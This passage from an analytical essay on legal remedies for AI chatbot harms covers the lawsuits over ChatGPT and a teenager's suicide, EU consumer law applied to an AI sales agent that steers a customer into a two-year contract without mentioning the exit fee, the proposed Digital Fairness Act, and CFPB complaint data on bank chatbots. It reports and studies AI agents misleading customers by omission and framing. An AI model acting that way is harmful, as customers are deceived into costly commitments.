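California juries generally ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defect needn't be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat his parents' claim. But a defect is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, and it is very hard to determine what would have happened when a person exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot while much else was going on in his life.

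Counting the good and bad messages does not answer the question. If most of the 100 referrals came after December, when Adam is said to have first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, he received about one a day, but by the end he was sending over 300 messages on some days. One harmful reply at a critical moment could also matter more than dozens of earlier referrals, and one referral could have delayed a crisis by weeks, though the log would not show the delay. A referral may do less good if the chatbot then continues the same conversation.

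The Raines argue that Adam's use soared after OpenAI loosened its rules in February 2025, but it was already rising before that, and one person's history has no comparison group. Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots can separate the effects of a chatbot's design from the reasons people use it, but they estimate average effects rather than the effect on a particular person.

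A design-defect claim makes the comparison more definite. The jury can ask what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had ended these conversations or alerted someone after the flags began to accumulate, without working out what each message did. Engineers could run the alternative design on Adam's messages to see what it would have written, though they could not learn how he would have responded. Garcia's failure-to-warn claim depends even less on the chat log, because she had to show that a warning would have led her to keep her son off the app, which a parent can testify to.

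### Compensation, design changes and cost

The Raines want damages and a court order requiring changes to the product, including age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Such an order would protect people who never sue, which damages alone might not do. It could also cut off some users who find it helpful to talk about suicidal thoughts, so a court would have to consider its effects on people other than the plaintiffs.

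Both companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed, although the companies also faced pressure from regulators and the press. The Raines dismiss OpenAI's changes as cosmetic because the company did not restore its old rule of refusing.

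Garcia's settlement presumably gave her some redress, but it didn't publicly establish what the chatbot did or whether its design was defective. Other parents can't learn from it what evidence would be enough. A trial in the coordinated cases could answer those questions, but at great expense and more than a year after the Raines sued. In their memorandum asking the Superior Court of California to coordinate the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected terabytes of data and many expert witnesses. The data would go far beyond what Ana could get with an Article 15 request, since American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents and safety tests. But lawyers will take on that work only when the possible damages are large.

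A state can sue over a practice that affects many residents, which spares each of them the cost of hiring a lawyer, but the state chooses which practices to pursue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

Ana couldn't use this route even if a lawyer worked for free. American product-liability law generally covers injuries and damage to property, not purely financial losses such as an exit fee. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, which avoids the argument about services. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not Ana's €276.

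## EU consumer law: judging the whole sales conversation

Consumer law covers purely financial losses like Ana's, and in the EU it lets a court judge everything a company does to make a sale. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) prohibits unfair commercial practices and defines a commercial practice as "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Twelve turns of a sales chat are a course of conduct, so Ana doesn't need to show that the provider made a decision about her, as Article 22 would require, or point to a false sentence in the chat.

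A company's conduct can count as a commercial practice even if it affects only one person. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong dates for a bill, and he incurred an extra charge when he tried to leave. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice even if the mistake was unintentional and affected only him. It didn't matter that he could have found the right dates himself. The ruling is important for AI agents because they write a different text for every customer, and a company could otherwise dismiss one bad chat as a mishap rather than a practice.

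The directive covers only harms linked to a product. A general chatbot that misstates a tax rule isn't selling anything by doing so, and deciding not to file a tax return isn't a decision about a product. The directive would probably not help the person who believed the chatbot, unless it used the false rule to sell her something, such as paid tax software.

### Misleading and aggressive practices

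The directive bans some practices outright and judges the rest by general tests. One covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence. The more specific tests suit a conversation better:

| Practice | What the trader does | Example in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading action | Gives false information, or deceives the average consumer through the overall presentation, even if every fact is correct | Calls a plan "flexible" after the customer mentions moving |
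| Misleading omission | Leaves out, hides or delays information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision | Never states the exit fee |
| Aggressive practice | Significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence | Keeps pressing a customer who has refused and has said she is desperate |

These rules help Ana where a common-law misrepresentation claim is weakest, because they expressly cover silence and literally true statements. For omissions and aggressive practices, the directive also requires the judge to consider the practice in its factual context, with all its features and circumstances. The judge therefore has to read turn 3 before deciding whether the silence about the fee was misleading.

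In each case, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken. The Court reads this term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), an Italian supermarket had advertised a laptop that a customer couldn't find in the shop. The Court held that even the decision to enter a shop is a transactional decision. Ana's decision to go ahead without asking what it would cost to leave may therefore count.

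Her chat doesn't seem aggressive. Undue influence means using a position of power to pressure the consumer, and the agent didn't pressure her. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a telecoms company had customers sign their contracts while a courier waited. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned that any delay would mean worse terms. A chat might likewise be aggressive if the agent told a hesitant customer that she would lose the price if she closed the chat.

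### The average consumer and Compass Banca

The average consumer is a legal benchmark, not a statistical one. The usual definition, quoted in Lewis Silkin's law firm note *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), is someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The judge instead considers the average member of a particular group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, the group is identifiable and especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen the effect. Ana is an ordinary customer, so the general benchmark applies to her.

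If judges took that benchmark to mean a perfectly rational reader, it would defeat most complaints about steering. The Court considered that reading in *Compass Banca* (2024, case C-646/22). Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. It said it had made clear that customers could have the loan without the insurance. Italy's consumer authority was concerned about framing, which is when the way options are presented changes what people choose. It worried that customers who saw the two offers together might think they needed both. The authority asked the lender to leave seven days between the two signatures, and ruled the practice aggressive when the lender did not comply.

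The Court held that a reasonably well-informed and careful person can still have cognitive biases, and that a judge may take their influence into account. But a mere risk of bias isn't enough, because the practice must be likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. Selling the loan and the insurance together is therefore not unfair in all circumstances. If an authority finds that a particular trader's practice is unfair, EU law allows it to order a reasonable period between signing the two contracts, unless a less intrusive measure would work as well.

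Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling a cautious update of the average-consumer benchmark. Ana can use the ruling to argue that the word "flexible" in turn 5, which came after she mentioned a move, presented the whole plan as suitable for someone who might leave. She can add that a careful person could have read the later messages with that impression in mind. The ruling doesn't establish how she could prove that this framing made a difference.

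Ana's provider could also argue that an exit fee is a minor detail to the average consumer, since most broadband customers aren't about to move. Ana would answer that the judge should imagine a reasonably careful person who has had this conversation, including turn 3. Her reading seems better, since the directive's test is what the consumer needs to know "according to the context", and the context here is a private conversation.

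### Did the provider omit the exit fee?

The omission test requires Ana to show that the fee was material, that the provider left it out or hid it, and that this was likely to change the average consumer's decision.

The fee was material if the average consumer needed to know about it to make an informed decision. Any customer would want to know about a possible charge of several hundred euros, and Ana, who had just said she might move, needed to know. The EU's 2018 telecoms code supports this by requiring broadband providers to inform customers of early termination charges, and to give them a short contract summary, including the conditions for ending the contract, before the contract binds them. The provider will struggle to argue that the fee was immaterial when EU law requires it to disclose such fees in advance. But if it sent Ana a summary that clearly stated the fee, the omission claim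 would probably fail.

Without a summary, the provider has to rely on the link in turn 9. Under Article 7 of the directive, hiding material information or giving it in an unclear or ambiguous way counts as omitting it. If the medium limits space or time, the judge must consider those limits and anything the trader did to provide the information elsewhere. A link makes sense in a small banner advertisement, but a chat has room for the eleven-word sentence "If you leave early, you pay €18 for each remaining month".

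Small changes to turn 9 would affect the result:

| What the agent writes in turn 9 | Is there probably an omission? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the terms | Yes |
| A link to the terms | Yes, given turns 3 and 5 |
| A link, with a warning that leaving early costs money | Doubtful, because Ana knows to check but doesn't know the amount |
| The fee per remaining month | No |

The provider's best reply is that a circumspect person reads a two-year contract before accepting it. *UPC Magyarország* is only a partial answer to this, because the cable company gave false information, while Ana's provider gave correct information in an inconvenient place. *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) is a little closer. A satellite TV company advertised its monthly price prominently and its half-yearly card fee much less prominently. The Court held that splitting a price and highlighting one part of it is misleading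 if this makes the offer look better than it is and is likely to affect the consumer's decision. But every subscriber had to pay the card fee, whereas Ana's fee applies only to people who leave early. Her claim therefore depends on turn 3, when the agent learned that she might leave early.

The remaining question is what an informed customer would have done. The plan pays off on average if the chance of moving is below about 41%, so the provider can argue that many informed customers would have accepted it. But that comparison leaves out the option of waiting. Ana could have kept her monthly contract for six months, found out whether she was moving, and taken the new plan if she wasn't.

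Suppose *p* is her chance of moving after six months, and that otherwise she stays for the full two years. Taking the plan at once gains her €192 if she stays and costs her €276 if she moves. Waiting gains her €144 if she stays (18 months at €8) and costs her nothing if she moves. The average advantage of accepting at once is

48(1 − *p*) − 276*p* = 48 − 324*p* euros,

which is positive only if *p* is below about 15%. A customer who tells her provider that she may move probably puts the chance higher than that. If the same offer would still have been available six months later, an informed and careful customer would probably have waited. The provider could weaken this argument by proving that the offer was about to end.

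### What remedy follows

Since 2022, Article 11a of the directive has required EU countries to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to "proportionate and effective remedies", including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or termination of the contract. Before then, the directive let each country decide whether individuals could claim anything, and many of the sanctions were orders and fines that brought consumers no money.

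Ana could ask a court for €276 in compensation or to end the contract without paying the fee. The judge can use the average consumer as the standard for deciding whether the practice was unfair, but to get compensation, Ana still has to show that the practice caused her own loss.

Countries may set the conditions for these remedies, so the same chat can have different results in different places. German law gives consumers damages only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently, so in Germany Ana might have to argue about how carefully the provider tested its agent. Dutch law lets a consumer annul a contract that resulted from an unfair practice, so in the Netherlands she could ask the court to undo the sale.

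### The right of withdrawal

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online or by phone. They don't have to give a reason or prove that the company did anything wrong. If Ana had read the terms the weekend after the chat, she could have cancelled the plan without needing the transcript, and paid at most for the days she had used.

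This remedy suits conversations well because it applies whichever turn went wrong, and even if none did. It lets the customer reconsider without the agent. The gap that the Italian authority wanted in *Compass Banca* has a similar purpose, but it comes before the customer signs, whereas this remedy applies afterwards.

The 14-day withdrawal period doesn't help Ana because it runs from the day she accepted the plan, and she discovers the fee only when she moves six months later. A period long enough to cover her move would solve this, but the provider offered the discount because customers commit for two years. If everyone could leave without a fee after six months, the provider would probably raise the price or stop offering the plan.

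Ana may still be able to withdraw if the provider never told her about the right to do so. The withdrawal period then lasts another 12 months, and a customer who withdraws in that time generally doesn't have to pay for the service she has received. Ana would not owe the €324 and could claim back the €192 she paid over six months. The provider has to prove that it informed her, so this is one of the few situations in which a missing record disadvantages the provider more than the customer. But most large providers include the notice in their standard confirmation email, and this one could also argue that Ana only changed an existing contract rather than making a new one.

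### Explanations and human help in financial services

*Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) strengthened the rules for financial services sold at a distance, such as through a website or an app. EU countries had to pass national laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026. Where a more specific EU law has its own requirements for explanations, that law applies instead.

Article 16d, which the directive inserted into the Consumer Rights Directive, requires the trader to explain the proposed contract before the consumer commits. The explanation must allow her to assess whether the contract suits her needs and financial situation, and must cover its main features and the specific effects it may have on her. If the trader uses online tools, she is entitled to human intervention on request before the contract is concluded and, in justified cases, afterwards. The legislators had chatbots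 and automated investment advice in mind.

This right to a human requires only that the trader uses such a tool, whereas human intervention under Article 22 requires a decision. A bank's customer can therefore request a human while she is still asking questions.

Suppose Ana had opened a two-year savings account through a bank's AI agent, and the account charged for early withdrawal. Once she said she might move and need the money, a link to the terms would hardly have explained how the account would affect her. She could also have asked for an employee, but as in the broadband chat, she might have seen no reason to, because a customer who has been steered often thinks the conversation is going well. The duty to explain would help her more because it applies whether or not she asks.

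After she discovers the charge, she would have to persuade the bank that hers is a "justified case". The directive guarantees her a conversation with a person but doesn't require that person to have the power to cancel the charge. Without that power, the right improves the customer service she receives but doesn't make the charge contestable.

News reports can make the right sound broader than it is. In July 2026, the Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described a new right in Ireland for people shopping over the phone, and Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* attributed it to new EU rules. The timing suggests that Ireland was implementing this directive. If so, the right covers a bank's customers but not a broadband customer like Ana.

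From 1 January 2027, California residents will have a general right to ask for a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day. These deadlines prevent a company from technically complying while leaving the customer in an endless queue.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

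On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 EU countries. The existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices would stay largely the same. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

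Article 26 sets new rules for software that can make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that the rules cover both independent shopping agents and retailers' own assistants. When a consumer first uses one, she must choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a maximum price), or none. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that an agent that asks for confirmation must first present key information about the contract, including the price and the trader's identity.

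If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen to let it act alone. William Fry compares this to a human agent's duty to put the client first. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

These rules mainly protect people from contracts that an agent makes without their agreement, but Ana agreed to her contract herself. She also knew she was talking to her broadband provider, so she would have learned little from a notice that it prefers its own plans. The duty to present key information would help her only if it covered the exit fee.

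Article 10 may be more useful to Ana. It would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This could cover the version of her case in which a separate sales program never receives turn 3, because a court could examine the provider's design as well as its messages. She would still have to show that a chat with these programs was likely to mislead people, not just that it worked badly for her.

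The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerability. The directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. People often tell an agent about a death or a lost job during a conversation, so a company could find it harder to claim that it couldn't have known about the consumer's situation.

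In a 2026 press release from her party, the SPÖ, Austrian MEP Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed a planned right to a human contact person. She gives the example of a passenger who tries to claim compensation for a cancelled flight and gets stuck in an endless loop with a chatbot. An earlier Commission consultation had raised the idea of letting people speak to a human when they complain, according to the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody. Such a right would come at a better time for Ana than a right to human help during the sale, because by the time she complains she knows what she wants to ask.

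In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposed Act but leave open whether it protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

### Proof, enforcement and cost

A standard that depends on context is hard to apply without a record of it. If the provider has deleted the chat, Ana has to prove that the agent never mentioned the fee and that she had told it about the move. The 2005 directive helps a little, since courts can require a trader to prove that its factual claims are accurate. But Ana's provider can easily prove that customers may change the speed of the "flexible" plan. The telecoms code helps more, because a provider that complied with it should be able to produce the contract summary. If it can't, Ana has a good argument that she didn't receive one, though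 she would still need evidence of turn 3.

Publyon's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that the Commission's 2024 review of EU consumer law named insufficient enforcement and differences between national laws among the obstacles to better protection. The new proposal would let the Commission investigate some widespread violations itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) think the act could improve consumer protection and legal certainty if authorities enforce it consistently.

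Fines don't repay Ana, but consumer associations in the EU can sue for compensation on behalf of many people. If 5,000 customers had each lost €276, the claim would be worth €1.38 million, enough to pay for lawyers and experts. But because the directive takes context into account, differences between the customers' situations would make a joint claim harder. One might have mentioned a move, another might have asked about exit fees and got a correct answer, and a third might have stayed for two years and saved money. The association would have an easier case if it could show that the same instruction led the agent to omit the fee in all the chats.

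Companies object to the cost of another law. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* adds that the current rules are still becoming established, while cross-border investigations and class actions are increasing. The objection has some force for Ana's chat, which the 2005 directive probably covers already. It is weaker for manipulative design in general, because the EU ban on deceptive interfaces applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers.

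*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission's impact assessment estimates the proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That figure covers the whole package, most of which does not concern AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal works for EDRi, which supports stricter rules, and argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

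A company that can't predict which facts a judge will consider material may instruct its agent to mention every fee and condition in every chat, and customers will learn to skip the warnings. A web page can hardly avoid this problem, because it has to serve every visitor. But Ana's agent had information suggesting that she might move, so it could have given her the one warning that mattered.

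## US bank chatbots: what consumer complaints show

A regulator can act for customers who never sue, but it must first learn that something is going wrong, often from complaints. In the United States, people can complain about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to the companies and expects written answers. US banks have used chatbots with millions of customers for years. The CFPB's records include clear accounts of conversations that went wrong, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

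### The CFPB's 2023 study

The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023) drew on the agency's complaint database. Its other sources were public studies, news articles and press releases, according to Orrick's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots May Pose Risks for Financial Institutions, CFPB Says* (2023), a note by a law firm that advises financial companies. The study includes no tests of the banks' chatbots and no count of complaints about them.

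By then the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots. The CFPB cited a market-research estimate that over 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The percentage probably refers to adults, because 98 million is about 29% of all US residents. The agency also cited savings of $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per conversation, compared with human staff. That figure comes from a 2017 forecast, so it reflects expected savings rather than measured ones.

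The study describes several ways these conversations fail. Some chatbots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. Others recognise it but can only repeat the information the customer says is wrong. The CFPB also describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps giving the same unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human. Older customers and people whose main language isn't English may be more likely to get stuck, as Sweet reported in *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* (2023).

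One consumer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant sent them in circles, and they expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another wanted to tell a debt collector that they owed it nothing, but the chat kept asking them to log in to an account they didn't have. A third was trying to refinance a mortgage, but the lender couldn't open their credit report because it appeared to be frozen. The credit reporting company's chatbot confirmed that the report was not frozen, but the consumer had been trying to reach a human for two weeks.

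In the third case, the chatbot may have accurately reported what the company's system contained and still failed the customer, whose complaint was that the system didn't match what the lender saw. All three cases are misunderstandings in which the person knew the conversation was failing. None of the complaints the CFPB quoted describes someone being steered into a commitment, as Ana was.

In 2023, most of the industry used at least some simple chatbots that followed decision trees or matched keywords, so some of these complaints involve older technology. A current language model would have little trouble recognising "I never bought this" as a dispute, but it can open a dispute only if the bank has connected it to its dispute system.

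### How a missed dispute can cost legal rights

US bank customers gain some rights when they notify the bank of a problem. For debit cards and electronic transfers, a customer can report an error orally or in writing until 60 days after the bank sent the first statement that shows it. The bank then generally has ten business days to investigate. It can take longer, but usually only if it credits the money to the customer's account in the meantime.

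Suppose a customer tells the chatbot about a $90 monthly payment she never authorised. The chatbot replies with the date, the amount and the recipient's name. Nobody at the bank begins an investigation, but she may think someone has already checked the payment. If she returns after the 60-day deadline, the bank no longer has to follow the procedure for errors. She can also lose the money from later payments that the bank would have stopped if she had told it in time.

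Under the law on unauthorised transfers, a customer gives notice when she takes the steps reasonably necessary to get the information to the bank, even if no employee receives it. She can reasonably argue that typing it into the bank's own chat was such a step. But she has to prove what she typed and when, so she is in much the same position as Moffatt would have been without the screenshot.

Credit card customers have less room for error because, to use the federal procedure for billing errors, they generally have to send a written notice to a particular address within 60 days. A chat message counts only if the card company accepts notices that way. The procedure lets the customer withhold the disputed amount while the company investigates, and the company can't report that amount as unpaid during that time. If a chatbot thanks a customer for raising a concern and writes that it has noted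 the details, that may be true, but she could easily conclude that she has done everything necessary and miss the deadline.

The CFPB warned that banks risk breaking the law if their chatbots don't recognise that a customer is invoking a federal right. In its press release, the CFPB advised them not to make a chatbot their main customer service channel when it clearly can't meet customers' needs. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB warns AI chatbots in banking must comply with law* (2023) pointed out that the agency proposed no new rules, and the agency stated in a note in the study that it was not interpreting existing ones.

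### The banking industry's reply

In FOX Business' *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots*, Brooke Ybarra of the American Bankers Association replied that chatbots were an additional service, that customers could still talk to a representative, and that most rated their bank's service highly. A survey commissioned by her association in 2022 found that 86% of Americans with a bank account were satisfied or very satisfied with their main bank, and 95% rated its customer service as good or better, according to OBA's *Survey finds customers happy with banks* (2022). The association reported similar results from a survey in autumn 2025, with 89% satisfied and 95% rating the service as good or better.

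If chatbots had made banking much worse for most people, these numbers would probably have fallen. But the questions were about banks in general, and many customers have nothing to dispute in a given year. A satisfied customer may also have been misled without knowing it, like Ana, who would have given her broadband provider a good rating for six months.

Orrick objected, more persuasively, that the CFPB did not acknowledge that human representatives may make similar mistakes. One of the study's own examples supports this. A customer was told in a chat that the bank would open a dispute and provisionally credit the money within 48 hours, but no dispute appeared. A second "chat agent" made the same promise, again without result, and the customer then spoke to a third. These agents may well have been human. The customer was harmed either way, but if the agents were human, the complaint is not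 evidence against chatbots.

John Berlau of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, told FOX Business that the CFPB was trying to become an AI regulator without authority from Congress. He thought customers who dislike chatbots could go elsewhere. The CFPB had already noted in the study that borrowers have little or no choice of the company that collects their mortgage payments, and that people often discover how bad a bank's customer service is only once they have a problem. Berlau agreed that a company should face the same penalties for deceiving people through AI as through employees, which is close to what the tribunal held in *Moffatt*.

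### The complaints of 2025

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) covers about 6.6 million complaints from 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and almost 19 times as many as in 2019. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of them. These were the five largest categories:

| Product | Complaints | Most common issue | Closed with only an explanation | Closed with a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
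| Credit or consumer reporting | 5,806,800 | Incorrect information on a report | 51% | Under 1% |
| Debt collection | 387,400 | Attempts to collect a debt not owed | 66% | Under 1% |
| Credit card | 114,100 | Problem with a credit report or score | 63% | 12% |
| Checking or savings account | 104,200 | Managing an account | 83% | 10% |
| Money transfers and virtual currency | 102,900 | Other transaction problem | 94% | 2% |

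Companies answered 99.6% of the complaints they received on time. They provided non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record or restoring access to an account, in 37% of cases, and an explanation without any relief in 53%. Companies choose which outcome to report, but CFPB staff review the responses and think companies generally choose correctly.

The CFPB didn't mention chatbots in this report. The issues it named identify the product and what went wrong, but not whether the customer had dealt with an automated agent. Customers complained about long waits, repeated transfers and difficulty reaching live agents, and some received wrong or conflicting information from representatives. Some of these "representatives" may have been chatbots, but the totals don't show whether any were. If most were human, these complaints support Orrick's objection that people make the same mistakes.

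AI appears in the report only as a way of filing complaints. The CFPB thinks language models and AI agents help bad actors flood the system with duplicate and false submissions. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, although one credit reporting company accounted for over 90% of those. The agency now tells people to dispute errors with the credit reporting companies before filing a complaint with the CFPB, and it plans stronger identity checks. The number of complaints may therefore fall in 2026 even if companies don't treat their customers any better.

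Harm like Ana's could already be in the data, recorded as a different problem. Among the 13,500 complaints about personal loans, the most common issue was unexpected fees or interest. Some borrowers described hidden costs or misleading sales tactics. The companies typically replied that they had provided the loan terms during the application, and they closed 86% of these complaints with only an explanation. Ana's provider would give the same reply about its exit fee. If an AI agent had talked some of these borrowers into their loans, their complaints would look the same as those from borrowers who hadn't read the terms on a web page.

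### Surveys of people who didn't complain

Surveys can reach customers who don't complain to a regulator. From January to March 2026, the market-research company JD Power surveyed 18,028 US bank and credit card customers about apps and websites. According to JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026), 28% of customers who used the apps of national banks and card companies used a virtual assistant. This figure can't be compared directly with the 37% from 2022 because the two describe different groups.

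People who used the assistants were 18 points more satisfied with the app overall, on a 1,000-point scale. They were also younger and used the app more, so the assistants may not have caused the difference. Satisfaction with the assistants dropped sharply when people tried to solve a problem, dispute a charge or deal with fraud. The press release gives no figure for this drop, but the drop is consistent with the CFPB's finding three years earlier that chatbots help with basic questions and do worse as problems become more complex. Customers with a dispute are probably less happy to begin with, so some of the drop might have occurred with human staff too.

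Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 20,000 people in 14 countries, including the UK and four EU members. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said it brought them no benefit, which Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report* puts at 13 percentage points above the average for all AI tasks. Qualtrics sells software for managing customer experience, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. "Fails" in the title refers to customers reporting no benefit, which is different from harm. A customer who got no benefit may have lost only a few minutes, while Ana would probably have said that her chat was useful because it found her a cheaper plan.

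The survey is more useful for showing what people do after any bad experience with a company. Only 29% told the company directly, down from about 37% in 2021, and 30% told nobody. Most commonly, people talked to friends and family (42%).

### Why complaints undercount conversation-level harm

Someone who complains about a misleading conversation must first notice the harm, then connect it to the conversation, and then decide that complaining is worth the trouble. People drop out at each step. Suppose an agent misleads 10,000 people about a fee. If 30% notice, half of those connect it to the chat, and 5% of those complain to a regulator, the number of complaints is

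10,000 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 75.

The regulator hears from fewer than one in a hundred of the people affected. The percentages are invented, but the last one, 5%, isn't extreme. If 29% of people complain to the company, as in the Qualtrics survey, and 5% complain to the regulator, then about one in six of those who complain to the company goes on to the regulator. Most people who go to the regulator do seem to try the company first. In 2025, 92% of those who complained to the CFPB about checking or savings accounts said they had.

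A regulator can't multiply 75 by 133 to recover the original number, because it doesn't know the percentages. If only 10% of people notice, the same 75 complaints mean the agent misled 30,000 people. People who lose a lot are also more likely to notice and complain, so the complaints will overstate the typical loss and understate the number of people who lost something.

Trends in complaints are just as hard to interpret. If the agent became more persuasive next year and misled 15,000 people, but only 15% of them noticed, the regulator would receive about 56 complaints, assuming the other percentages stayed the same. Complaints would have fallen by a quarter even though the number of people misled had risen by half, and the company could present the fall as evidence that its agent had improved.

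### Why complaints overcount annoyance

Complaint data also have the opposite bias, because people readily notice and report frustrating conversations that do no lasting damage. Compare the misled customers with 10,000 people whom a chatbot keeps in a loop for 20 minutes before they reach a human:

| Step | Misled about a fee | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
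| Notice the problem | 30% | 100% |
| Connect it to the chat | 50% | 100% |
| Complain to a regulator | 5% | 2% |
| Complaints | 75 | 200 |

The loop produces more than twice as many complaints because everyone in it notices the problem and knows that the chat caused it. Only 1,500 of the 10,000 customers misled about the fee know both things, although those who do are more likely to complain than people in the loop (5% against 2%). If each misled customer lost €276, as Ana did, the group lost €2.76 million. The people in the loop lost about 3,300 hours in total, which matters, but most would have forgotten it within a week. A regulator that set its priorities by the number of complaints would address the loop first.

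Getting stuck in a chatbot loop can harm customers as well as annoy them. The credit card customer who couldn't get out of the loop expected to pay a late fee, and a loop can keep someone from reporting a fraudulent payment in time. A regulator therefore shouldn't dismiss complaints about loops as mere irritation, and it needs to know what happened to the customer afterwards.

Some US bank customers have lost time, and probably money, because a chatbot couldn't handle their problem, and in 2026 customers were still much less satisfied with virtual assistants when they had a dispute. I don't think anyone can estimate from these data how often chatbots harm people, or whether they do so more often than human staff. The data provide almost no evidence either way on steered commitments.

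### What a complaint form could ask

Asking complainants a few extra questions would make complaints about conversations much easier to find and assess. Ana would complain to a telecoms regulator, not the CFPB, but the same questions would work for both.

| Question | Who answers | The answer in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did you use a chat or voice assistant before the problem arose, and was it automated? | Customer, then company | Yes, an AI agent |
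| When was the conversation, and when did you notice the problem? | Customer | Six months apart |
| What did you want, and what did you believe afterwards? | Customer | A cheaper plan that she could leave easily |
| What did you do as a result? | Customer | Accepted a 24-month contract |
| Did you ask for a human, and did you reach one? | Customer | She didn't ask |
| What did you lose, including time and missed deadlines? | Customer | A €324 fee, less €48 in savings |
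| What does the full record contain, or when did you delete it? | Company | All twelve turns, the system instructions and any profile |
| How many customers had a similar conversation? | Company | Known only to the provider |

The question about belief matters most for subtle misinformation. A complaint that "the agent lied about the fee" is easy to reject, because the agent never mentioned the fee. But if Ana writes that she believed she could leave easily, a reviewer can look for the messages that gave her that impression. The two dates help the regulator interpret complaint totals. If complaints about an agent typically arrive six months after the chat, the regulator knows it can learn little about this month's conversations from this month's total.

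The company has to confirm whether the agent was automated, since customers often can't tell. It should also supply the record of the conversation. Companies are already supposed to attach relevant documents when they answer CFPB complaints, but the CFPB found that they sometimes refer to documents without attaching them. A transcript may contain account numbers and other sensitive details, so the regulator would have to store it securely and remove those details before publishing anything.

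A longer form might discourage some people from complaining. To limit this, the form could ask everyone only the first question and show the others to people who answer "yes" or "not sure". Regulators would also need to know how many conversations each company's agent has, because 75 complaints from 100,000 chats would be a rate 100 times higher than 75 from 10 million.

People who never notice a problem won't fill in a complaint form. To find them, a regulator could randomly select 1,000 customers who bought a plan through an agent and ask each of them what it would cost to leave after six months. If 200 got the answer badly wrong, the regulator could estimate that about 20% of such customers were mistaken, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. It should ask the same question of people who bought the plan on an ordinary web page, because many of them won't know the exit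 fee either. Only the difference between the groups could be due to the agent, and even that might arise because different kinds of people choose to use a chat.

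## Experiments that measure harm over many turns

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a material slip in each reply, meaning an error or omission that could change what the user does. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 replies is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

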